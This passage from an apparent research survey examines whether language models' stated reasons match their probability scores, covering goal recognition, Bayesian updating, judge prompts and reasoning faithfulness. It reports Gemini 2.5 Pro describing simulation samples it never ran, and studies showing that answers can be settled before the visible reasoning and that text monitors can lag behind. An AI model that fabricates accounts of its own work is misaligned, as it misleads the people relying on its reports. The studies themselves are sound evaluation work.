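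Partial observability adds a problem that has little to do with weighing evidence. Because the prompt includes no warning of gaps, a model may treat the observed actions as a complete sequence, which often breaks the rules of the domain. For example, if the hand picks up E, puts it down and picks up C, but the middle action is missing, the hand seems to pick up C while still holding E.

Gusmão and colleagues print four responses to such lists, and the models handled them in four different ways:

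| Model | Observability | Reaction to the conflict | Answer | Did it return the true goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 10% | Ignored it and matched facts anyway | "ash", with a score of 0.109 | No |
| GPT-OSS | 30% | Declared the goal impossible to determine | All 21 goals, at 1/21 each | Yes, in the tie |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | Noted it and relied on the last action | "paw" | Yes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 10% | Called the sequence impossible and stopped | None | No |

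In the first response, GPT-OSS worked out which facts would hold after the observed actions, then calculated what fraction of each goal's facts these covered. All four facts of "ash" were present, so GPT-OSS ranked it first, but the agent was passing through that arrangement on the way to another goal. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake when it treated the finished tower "cut" as part of "curt".

The scoring rule in the "ash" response also differs from the one GPT-OSS gave after seeing D stacked on E. The "ash" rule uses the fraction of a goal's facts that match, while the other uses the number. A goal with three of its four facts in place scores higher than one with four of six under the fraction rule, but lower under the counting rule. Each of GPT-OSS's top scores can follow from the explanation given with it, but the rule changes from one problem to the next without a stated reason.

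The model's uniform score of 1/21 also follows from its explanation, if the model could learn nothing from an inconsistent list of actions. But it could learn something, because each listed action still happened even if the steps around it are missing, and some goals require that action more than others.

GPT-5.4's response is the most useful of the four. The observed actions were unstacking A from C, picking up P and stacking P on A. The response notes that the hand could not pick up P while holding A, then concludes that P ended up on A anyway, and only "paw" includes that fact. But its description of the initial state has D on A and R on P, so the agent must also have moved D before the first action and R before the second. The response omits both moves and calls the first action applicable. The score still follows from the reasons given, because the last action alone is enough to identify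 "paw".

Qwen 3.5 correctly inferred that the hand cannot pick up C while holding E. It classified the sequence as invalid and gave no scores to compare with its reasoning.

Gaps might also contribute to the dip at 30 per cent. In Blocks World, a list at 10 per cent observability contains only 1.8 actions on average, so there are few chances for one action to contradict another. At 30 per cent it contains 4.9, which allows more contradictions, and at 100 per cent there are none. GPT-5.4's largest gain, of 23.5 points, comes between 70 and 100 per cent. This is consistent with gaps having lowered its score, but the landmark method, which doesn't depend on the sequence being coherent, gained 11 points over the same step, so the extra evidence accounts for part of the gain. Adding a sentence about missing actions to the prompt and rerunning the problems would help separate the two causes.

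### Mismatches with sparse and full evidence

Gusmão and colleagues report that GPT-4o's mismatches change as it sees more actions. With few observations, it tends to mention a useful clue in its explanation but not use it in its scores, or to settle on one goal in the explanation when several fit equally well. With more observations, it gives higher scores to goals that its stated reasons count against. The evidence for this shift is thin. Of the three responses they cite for higher observability, one comes from a problem with only 30 per cent of actions observed, according to its caption, and the other two come from problems with 70 per cent observed.

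GPT-5.4 made yet another kind of error at full observability. In one problem, it had to follow a long series of moves that built a tower of ten blocks, including several moves that the agent later undid. It worked out the wrong final tower, stated that hypothesis 5 described that tower exactly, and chose that goal. The tower was entirely incorrect according to the paper's discussion, but had only one block out of place according to the caption. In either case, GPT-5.4 lost track of the blocks and based its choice on the mistaken result.

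The kind of error may plausibly change with the number of actions observed. With one or two actions, the hard part is judging how much they favour each goal, so errors would arise between the clue and the score. With forty actions, the hard part is keeping track of the blocks, and an error there can lead to a wrong score that matches its explanation. If so, comparing explanations with scores would catch fewer errors as the evidence grows. However, this pattern rests on a handful of selected responses from different models, and the problem with ten blocks was harder than the short words in other ways, and nobody has counted the kinds of mismatch at each level.

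In one response at 50 per cent observability, Qwen 3.5 correctly identified the goal from four observed actions: the hand unstacked R from P, put R down, picked up E and stacked it on R. Qwen 3.5 narrowed the candidates to "power" and "cower", then rejected "cower" on the grounds that C was still underneath A, which had not moved. The answer follows from the stated reasons, and Gusmão and colleagues praise the reasoning as sensible. But half the actions were missing, so the list could not show that A had stayed where it was, and an agent building either word would need all four observed actions.

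### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

Accuracy at five levels of observability measures updating indirectly. A more direct measure compares the change in a model's probabilities with the change the evidence justifies.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient for this purpose. It compares two possibilities, c₁ and c₂, before and after a piece of evidence x:

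expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule the two updates are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over a large set of cases.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to Jane Austen being a speaker's favourite author and 0.4 to William Shakespeare, with the rest going to other authors. The speaker then says they like social observers, and the model assigns this remark four times the probability if their favourite is Austen than if it is Shakespeare. The odds of Austen against Shakespeare should move from 1:2 to 2:1. If the model instead gives each author 0.3, the odds have moved in the right direction but only half as far as they should on a logarithmic scale. The table adds two more pieces of evidence, with the same shortfall each time.

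| Evidence | Expected update | Observed update |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as likely from an Austen reader | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Twice as likely from an Austen reader | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Four times as likely from a Shakespeare reader | −1.39 | −0.69 |

The coefficient for these three cases is 1, even though each of the model's updates is only half the expected size. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates, which is 0.5 here and would be 1 for an ideal reasoner.

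Imran and colleagues calculated both figures for models from five families, using 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and conversation history. Larger models had higher coefficients, from 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.743 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. But every model updated too little. The slopes ranged from about 0.30 to 0.48 in the comparison of small and large models from each family. Even in that Qwen 2.5 model, about a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction. The researchers suspect that the shortfall is related to the low probability the models assigned to the wording of the evidence, but they leave the cause open.

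These are internal estimates, taken from the probabilities the models assigned to words. The models wrote no scores or reasons. They were also trained only to predict text, so the result does not transfer directly to a chat model that writes out a probability.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first checked whether the probabilities that models gave as answers obeyed the basic rules of probability. For instance, two wordings of the same event should receive the same number. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 3 of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Seeing its earlier answers evidently helps a model keep its numbers consistent. With the goal recognition prompt, the model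 also sees its earlier scores, because it writes them all in one response, so scores that add up correctly are weak evidence of a stable underlying belief.

For their main test, Filbry and colleagues invented fictional proteins, each with its own distribution of measurements. The model receives the distributions, the starting probabilities and the results so far, then writes a probability for each protein. A program calculates the correct probabilities using Bayes' rule. In one example with four equally likely proteins, the measurement was −1.466. Xylocorein's measurements have a mean of −0.784 and a variance of 0.430, and Nebulase's have a mean of 0.943 and a variance of 0.808. The measurement has a density of about 0.354 under the first distribution, 0.012 under the second, and almost zero under the other two. Xylocorein should get a probability of 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967.

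With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. The order was right, but the odds were less than 2 to 1 when they should have been about 29 to 1. With reasoning on, the model calculated each density in turn and wrote 0.967 and 0.033. Its explanation determined the size of the lead as well as the ranking, which GPT-4o's explanations never did in the printed goal recognition responses. Turning reasoning on also changed the model's probabilities, which is better evidence that the reasoning mattered than agreement between the text and the numbers.

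The same pattern held across 40 runs. Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between the correct probabilities p and the model's probabilities q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over the possibilities. It is zero for a perfect match and about 0.32 for Gemma's first answer. Without reasoning, five models drifted from the correct probabilities within a few experiments. When they also chose which experiments to run, the probability they finally gave the true protein was over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. Three of these models have a reasoning mode, and their divergence stayed close to zero with it turned on. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off before the last step.

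The gains were smaller in Twenty Questions, where the model has to guess an animal. That game has no table of correct likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues compared each model's overall probabilities with those implied by its own judgements of single questions and answers. Reasoning helped all three models, but the best stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions. Goal recognition is more like this game than like the simple protein task, because the model is not told how likely each action is under each goal. It may judge those likelihoods poorly even if its arithmetic on stated likelihoods is good.

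A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but could not run code, and it described drawing and averaging samples as if it had done so. Its final probabilities had little relation to the correct ones. Instructing it not to simulate stopped the made-up samples but led to crude approximations, while letting it run code solved the problem.

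| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The first attempt is a rare case where readers can be sure that a stated reason did not produce a number, because the simulation never took place. Google's interface provides only a summary of Gemini's hidden reasoning, so the wording may not be the model's own. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, identified that it could not run code and used an approximation from the start.

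### Reasons and guesses over many rounds

An experiment with Rock-Paper-Scissors comes closer to goal recognition, because the model watches players act and infers their strategies. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) showed three models games of 200 rounds, with up to 50 recent rounds shown at a time. Each model had to name both players' strategies from a list of nineteen, such as always playing paper or copying the opponent's last move, and give brief reasons every 20 rounds.

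When one player favoured rock and the other always played paper, OpenAI's o3 named both strategies correctly in 57.5 per cent of rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 21.5 per cent and GPT-4o-mini in none. When both players mixed their moves in fixed proportions, o3 named both strategies correctly in 41.5 per cent of rounds and the other two models in none. All three models nearly always failed in a third game, in which one player reacted to the opponent. The results of that game are hard to interpret because Wang and Liu define the other player's strategy in two incompatible ways.

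GPT-4o-mini's forecasts hardly changed over the rounds, and its reasons often contradicted its guesses. It repeatedly wrote that the player who always chose paper was consistently playing paper, yet in six of its ten printed summaries it concluded that this player was copying or matching the opponent's last move. The opponent favoured rock, so a copier would have played rock about half the time. Consistently playing paper therefore rules out copying, much as GPT-4o's reasons ruled out "mow".

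Claude 3.7 made a subtler error in the same game. At rounds 120 and 140 it counted 52 per cent rock, 24 per cent paper and 24 per cent scissors for the first player. These figures nearly match the catalogue's rock-biased strategy, which plays 50, 25 and 25 per cent, but Claude decided that the closest match was uniform random play, with a third of each. It had correctly named the rock-biased strategy at round 20, when it had seen fewer moves. Wang and Liu did not count how often reasons and guesses disagreed, so these summaries illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

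### Calculating the update outside the model

One response to unreliable updating is to let the model judge the evidence and leave the arithmetic to a program. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, did this in a system that proposes and tests scientific hypotheses. The program asks a model n times whether a hypothesis is true, then asks n more times after showing it the experimental results. If k₁ of the first answers and k₂ of the second are "true", the updated probability is:

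(1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

In an addition from February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues explain why they don't just ask the model for an updated belief. They gave GPT-4o the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, to which it initially assigned a probability of 0.96. They then supplied 25 facts in favour and 25 against. GPT-4o's probability fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no prior belief, while the explicit calculation gave 0.74. The formula gives nearly the same figures if the model answers "true" 30 times out of 30 beforehand and 15 times out of 30 afterwards, since 46/62 is 0.74.

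The test covers a single hypothesis, and 0.74 is not the only defensible answer. If the 50 facts were equally likely whether the hypothesis was true or false, Bayes' rule would leave the probability at 0.96. The program's figure is lower because it counts the later answers as new evidence with the same weight as the earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues have since added a setting that lets users choose this weight. The example still shows that GPT-4o can almost entirely abandon a confident answer when given mixed evidence, so it is hard to attribute the model's flat accuracy in goal recognition to a general tendency to favor prior knowledge over new evidence.

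Filbry and colleagues doubt that models with a reasoning mode still need such strict external structure. When these models did the whole probability update themselves in Twenty Questions, their results were comparable to those of a system that fixes much of the calculation in advance. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities, so that beliefs stay coherent between conversations and people can inspect them.

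An external calculation helps with explanation because anyone can see how it produced the final number. A goal recogniser built this way would ask the model how likely each observed action is under each goal, then multiply and normalise the answers in code. To give "mow" a score of 1.0, GPT-4o would first have had to rate the moves of T, R and A as likely steps towards it, and a reader could have challenged each rating. The ratings would still come from the model, though, and the code would not explain them.

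## Whether the score comes before or after the reasoning

A model writes in order, so an explanation that comes after a score cannot have produced it. Reasoning that comes before the score can influence it, but doesn't have to.

A score written first can also shape its explanation. GPT-4o gave "mow" a score of 1.0, then wrote its explanation with that score already in the text. That may be why the explanation listed facts that rule the word out and then called it a perfect fit.

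### What the scores-first order controls for

Gusmão and colleagues had GPT-4o give its scores before its reasoning as a control. A model that reasons first might write a justification for a goal it already favours and then fit its scores to that text. They argue that GPT-4o's flat accuracy reflects a real failure to integrate evidence, because reasoning written after the scores could not have biased them.

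The control removes one explanation for GPT-4o's poor results but introduces another, because GPT-4o has to write the first goal's score before writing anything about the evidence. The scores must sum to one, so the first score depends on how all the other goals compare, and Blocks World has about twenty of them. The model has to make that whole comparison in the computation for a few tokens. Its results therefore show how well it weighs evidence without written reasoning, and it might do better if it could write out its reasoning first.

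Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the reasoning before the scores as a possible improvement, but leave open whether it would help models like GPT-4o. The protein experiments by Filbry and colleagues give some reason to think it might, since the models they tested came much closer to Bayes' rule with reasoning turned on. But those models have a built-in reasoning mode, which GPT-4o lacks.

### How much each model wrote before scoring

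The control works only if a model writes nothing before its scores. The average number of tokens generated per problem suggests that GPT-4o met this condition but GPT-OSS did not.

| Model | 10% observed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 956 | 919 | 904 | 914 | 883 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,216 | 1,220 | 1,242 | 1,233 | 1,128 |
| GPT-OSS | 6,824 | 10,302 | 10,626 | 11,221 | 7,836 |
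| Qwen 3.5 | 13,656 | 16,259 | 18,913 | 15,529 | 18,073 |

GPT-4o used about as many tokens as the answer itself requires. The template requires the model to list every candidate goal with its score, so the answer's length depends mostly on the number of goals. GPT-4o used 1,035 to 1,110 tokens in Blocks World but 350 to 430 in Campus, which has only two goals. GPT-OSS used at least 2,389 tokens in Campus.

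These totals can include text that never appears in the answer. On two problems, Qwen 3.5 returned only a few words of nonsense after generating around 12,000 tokens, which Gusmão and colleagues take as a sign of reasoning effort. GPT-OSS, another reasoning model, probably also generated thousands of hidden tokens per problem. If its visible answers were about as long as GPT-4o's, hidden reasoning made up 86 to 92 per cent of its output. GPT-OSS's format puts its hidden reasoning before the answer, so the model probably reasoned at length before writing its first score.

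The arithmetic also suggests that GPT-OSS reasoned before it settled on the scores. To give a goal 3/35, it needed the total number of matching facts across all the goals. To give "ash" 0.1091 for a perfect match, it needed the sum of all the candidates' match ratios, about 9.17. Both totals are much easier to work out in writing than within the computation that produces a single number.

If this inference is right, having to give scores first constrained GPT-4o but hardly affected GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's printed explanations would also not be its full reasoning, so a mismatch between an explanation and a score would not show that the hidden reasoning failed to support the score. Because GPT-OSS is an open-weight model, anyone who reruns the problems can save the hidden reasoning and compare it with the printed explanations and scores.

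It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 reasoned before scoring. It used only 245 to 340 more tokens than GPT-4o, and its longer explanations could account for the difference. Whether it reasoned first depends on its reasoning setting, which can't be determined from token totals, but the totals are probably too small to include as much hidden reasoning as GPT-OSS did.

Gusmão and colleagues attribute the gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-4o to a difference in how well the models integrate evidence, but some or all of it may come from GPT-OSS's chance to reason before scoring. That would help explain why GPT-OSS, a small open model, was more accurate than OpenAI's most advanced model at every level of observability. Writing more is not enough, though, since Qwen 3.5 wrote the most and did worst.

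GPT-OSS's output also grew longer as the share of observed actions rose to 70 per cent, then became shorter for complete plans in all four domains. Complete plans contain more actions but no gaps, so GPT-OSS may have used many of its tokens to interpret sequences that looked impossible because actions were missing.

A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same problems twice, once with the score before the reasoning and once with it after, and would test any model that has a reasoning mode with that mode on and off. If GPT-4o's accuracy rose with observability when it reasoned first, the prompt would partly explain its flat curve.

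### Whether an answer follows the reasoning before it

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers depend on hidden reasoning, which they call a thinking draft. They edited the end of a draft to support a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, then had the model answer from the edited draft.

There were two kinds of edit. A direct edit added a statement that the wrong option was the answer. For a plausible edit, GPT-4o-mini wrote a further step of reasoning that led to the wrong option. The model then answered either immediately or after writing a visible explanation.

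Let x be the question, T′ the edited draft, G the visible explanation and ∅ the absence of one. M is the model's final answer given all of these. Xiong and colleagues score each case on two measures:

draft reliance = 1 if M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, ∅), otherwise 0

draft-answer consistency = 1 if the final answer matches the conclusion of T′, otherwise 0

In one case, the question asked for a percentage of people from Tunisia, and the draft ended with answer B, 39 per cent. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B had to answer immediately, its answer was B. When it generated an explanation first, the explanation included the claim that 39 per cent or more was inconsistent with the data for Tunisia, and the answer was A, 24 per cent. The explanation changed the answer, so draft reliance is 0. The new answer also differs from the draft's, so its consistency is 0.

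Xiong and colleagues tested six open reasoning models. Four are smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and the names below give their sizes in billions of parameters. The other two, QwQ and OR1, had reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. The questions were 198 hard science problems from GPQA Diamond and 88 simpler factual questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. These are the average rates, in per cent, for drafts written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B:

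| Model | Reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 48.7 | 39.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| R1-8B | 68.2 | 43.5 | 78.4 | 57.3 |
| R1-14B | 71.2 | 46.4 | 93.1 | 64.6 |
| R1-32B | 67.1 | 40.8 | 94.5 | 81.8 |
| QwQ | 83.8 | 19.5 | 85.6 | 13.4 |
| OR1 | 66.8 | 29.9 | 78.1 | 49.6 |

On GPQA, every model gave the edited draft's conclusion as its answer less than half the time, averaged over both kinds of edit and both ways of answering. But after a direct edit, R1-7B gave the draft's conclusion in 76.8 per cent of cases when it answered immediately and in only 23.1 per cent when it explained itself first. The model was evidently doing more than summarising the draft when it explained itself. This is good evidence that text written before an answer can change the answer, and that reading only the hidden reasoning can mislead.

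A model can score 1 on "draft reliance" while ignoring its draft, because it also has the question and could give the same answer with or without an explanation. Xiong and colleagues therefore go too far in treating a score of 1 as showing that the draft alone determines the answer. This matters for QwQ, which has the highest reliance on GPQA and the lowest consistency. Its answer usually stayed the same with or without an explanation, but it usually wasn't the one that the edited draft recommended.

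Low consistency is also ambiguous. A draft may contain pages of sound reasoning for one option and then a single sentence in favour of another. A model that answers according to the reasoning is still using the draft, and it is more likely to be right. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from a draft's conclusion can improve accuracy, but they count it as unfaithful because someone monitoring the draft would expect a different answer.

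Training may have strengthened this tendency. OR1 is R1-32B with further reinforcement learning, and its consistency was 11 points lower than R1-32B's on GPQA and 32 points lower on MMLU. The extra training may have made OR1 better at resisting bad conclusions, less dependent on its drafts, or both. Consistency can also depend on which model wrote the draft. When the models worked from their own drafts, R1-14B's consistency on GPQA rose from 46.4 to 59.2 per cent, while QwQ's hardly changed.

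Xiong and colleagues also inserted misleading steps partway through drafts and let the models continue from there. Some steps relisted the answer options with shifted labels, and others altered the option the model had originally chosen. The researchers counted a continuation as faithful if it explicitly corrected the step and kept the original conclusion, or followed the step and changed the conclusion to match. In one unfaithful case, a step moved "19%" from label B to label C, but QwQ chose "B) 19%" without mentioning the change.

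Average faithfulness on this test ranged from 46 to 58 per cent on GPQA and from 49 to 68 per cent on MMLU. The wording of the step had a large effect. On GPQA, QwQ handled shifted labels faithfully in 40 per cent of cases when the step read like ordinary reasoning, but in 69 per cent when it read like a correction from outside. QwQ also had the highest average of the six models on GPQA, although its answers were the least likely to match an edited conclusion. A model can therefore be sensitive to the steps within a draft even if its answers often differ from the draft's conclusion.

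All these answers were choices between options, so an edit either changed the answer or did not, but a score can change by any amount. If deleting the only stated reason for giving a goal 0.8 lowered the score to 0.75, the reason had some influence, but not enough to account for the number. A version of this experiment for goal recognition would have to compare how far the score moved with how far it should have moved.

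### Verdicts with and without an explanation

Researchers who use language models as judges often ask for an explanation before the score, hoping to make the score more accurate. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this when they had a model score generated text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) adapts their prompts for OLMo2-32B, an open model, and reports closer agreement with human annotators when the score came first. Dropping the explanation also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. The result covers only one judge and one kind of task, but it is a counterexample to the idea that explaining first always helps.

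Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made the comparison with thirteen judges. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and asked the judges to choose the better answer in every pair or declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. They measured instability as the share of pairs for which swapping the order changed the verdict. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were much closer in quality.

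The standard prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, while the alternative asked for the verdict alone. This table gives the instability of six of the judges, in per cent:

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
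| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less stable on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that explanations are a necessary check in clear-cut cases and that the strongest judges can do without them in close ones. However, the judges did not divide clearly by strength on the hard set. GPT-4o-mini was the second least stable judge with explanations but became considerably more stable without them, while GPT-5-Chat became slightly less stable.

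Feng and colleagues also had each judge give every answer a separate numeric score, then checked how often the higher-scoring answer won the direct comparison. When they removed the explanations, agreement fell for nine of the thirteen judges on the easy set and rose for nine on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, for example, agreed with its own verdicts in 32.5 per cent of hard cases with explanations and 40.4 per cent without. When two answers are nearly equal, writing reasons may give a judge more chances to settle on a different consideration each time.

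In this experiment, asking for reasons first often changed the verdict, for better or worse. The reasons had some effect in those cases, though not necessarily the effect that their content would justify. The results don't cleanly measure the effect of reasoning, because the verdict-only prompt forbids only a visible explanation, and a judge such as DeepSeek-R1 can still reason in hidden text. A stable verdict can also be wrong, since a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

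### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Even when the reasoning comes first, the model's answer may be fixed long before the text reaches it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning performative in *Reasoning Theater*. They looked for it in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the GPT-OSS model used in the goal recognition study.

One study compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. A probe is a small model that predicts the answer from the large model's internal activations. Forced answering interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. A monitor is another language model that predicts the answer from the text so far. If the probe or the forced answer is right much earlier than the monitor, the model has an answer that isn't yet evident in its text.

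*Reasoning Theater*, the research company Goodfire's own summary of the work, reports that on MMLU the model's final answer could often be predicted before its written reasoning revealed it. Probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well above chance from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor lagged behind. The best probe was 88 per cent accurate, averaged over all positions in the text. In one history question, the probe was highly confident before the model had finished reading the prompt, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times.

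On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates, and the text tracked the model's internal state much more closely. Smaller models also used more of their reasoning to reach an answer on MMLU, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

Boppana and colleagues then stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident and used its prediction as the answer.

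| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

Most of the reasoning on MMLU could therefore be skipped with little loss of accuracy, though its content may still be true. A person who remembers a date might still work through the alternatives as a check, and occasionally catch a mistake. Some of the apparent hesitation was also genuine, since phrases that marked a change of course, such as "Wait", were twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident. But individual phrases did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to find when a model changed its answer.

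Goal recognition is probably closer to GPQA than to simple recall, at least for a small model like GPT-OSS-20B, because counting matching facts for twenty goals takes many steps and there is no stored answer to retrieve. Even so, the most likely goal could become clear early while its exact score still depended on later arithmetic. A probe for the chosen goal would not show when the score was settled, so the experiment would need a second probe for the score.

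### Confidence that grows with the reasoning

Reasoning can also make a score less informative by making the model more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured the probabilities that vision-language models assigned to the tokens of their own answers, with and without a chain of thought. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches and the model answered 3 in both conditions. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than without reasoning.

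Welch and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to what they call implicit answer conditioning. Once a reasoning trace has nearly stated a conclusion, the answer's tokens get a high probability because they fit the trace, even if the model misread the image. Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

To test this explanation, the researchers took 3,900 responses in which the answer already appeared in the reasoning and masked each mention of it. They left the final answer unchanged and recalculated its probability. The table shows how well that probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than random.

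| Text before the answer | Quality of the ordering |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored almost all of the lost quality, while masking random tokens restored little. This is strong evidence that mentions of the answer inflated the probabilities on these questions. The result was less clear on mathematical problems, where masking random tokens made the ordering much worse, perhaps because it broke the calculation.

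The more closely a model's confidence score depends on its reasoning, the more faithfully the reasoning explains the score, but the score may then measure only how firmly the text points to an answer. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, a chain of thought raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6 to 70.4 per cent, but the measure of how well token probability ranked its answers fell from 0.432 to 0.219.

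Other measures of confidence remained more reliable. Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. On MathVista, the score for how well this share ranked the answers rose from 0.345 to 0.684 with a chain of thought. They also asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Neither measure rose systematically with reasoning, although the yes-or-no measure became less useful in some comparisons, including with a version of the model trained to reason.

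None of these measures is a number the model writes, so the inflation may not carry over to reported scores. For example, when GPT-OSS gave its top goal a score of only 0.0857, the tokens that name the goal could still have had a probability close to one.

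## Whether the score reports the model's internal estimate

A model that writes a score of 0.7 may contain information that would support a better number. Researchers look for this information in the probabilities of the model's tokens, the spread of its answers when they repeat a question, and its internal activations. These sources can give different estimates, so a score may match one and not another.

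### Token probabilities, repeated sampling and probes

Before a model writes a grade from 1 to 10, it assigns a probability to each number, but the written grade doesn't show these probabilities. Suppose a model grading one essay assigns 0.6 to an 8, 0.3 to a 9 and 0.1 to a 7. For another essay, it assigns 0.6 to an 8, 0.2 to a 7 and 0.2 to a 5. If it always writes the most likely grade, both essays get an 8, but the averages weighted by probability are 8.2 and 7.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a major reason models' separate grades conflict with their direct comparisons.

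Token probabilities are harder to use for goal recognition scores, because a score such as 0.0857 takes several tokens. The result also depends on whether researchers read the probabilities before or after the model reasons. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o grade responses with and without writing a brief explanation first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its grade distribution averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after one. A narrow distribution after reasoning therefore doesn't show that the distribution was narrow beforehand.

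Repeated sampling needs no access to a model's internals. If GPT-4o picked "mow" in nine runs out of ten, its preference for that word would be stable. But a model that always picked the first goal in the list, regardless of the evidence, would be even more stable. When each run includes reasoning, sampling also mixes uncertainty about the answer with random differences in the reasoning text.

A linear probe predicts a quantity from the model's activations h, the numbers it computes at a particular layer and token:

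f(h) = Wh + b

Researchers fit W and b on examples where they know the quantity, without changing the language model, then test the probe on new examples. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes to recover the size of written numbers from the activations of Mistral-7B, with a median error of 2.3 per cent on constructed examples and 19 per cent on numbers from scientific papers.

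A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe is also trained on correct answers that the model never received, and it may do some of the inference itself. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe that could detect when a model's calculation used corrupted input, although the model's stated confidence did not reflect the problem. It also warns that reading a model's state is not the same as predicting its behaviour.

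### The distribution behind a grade

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a single grade leaves out. Twelve models graded the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, rating every response ten times. Even the most stable models gave a response their most common grade for it only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The grades also clustered near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B graded the preferred response higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs and tied the two in 42.5 per cent.

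Girrbach and colleagues then calculated a weighted grade from the probability p(i) of each grade i:

weighted grade = Σ i · p(i)

They also trained probes to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. The table shows how often each method ranked the preferred response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks. When written grades tied, the researchers picked a winner at random.

| Model | Written grade, 1–10 | Weighted grade | Probe |
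|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | failed | 73% |

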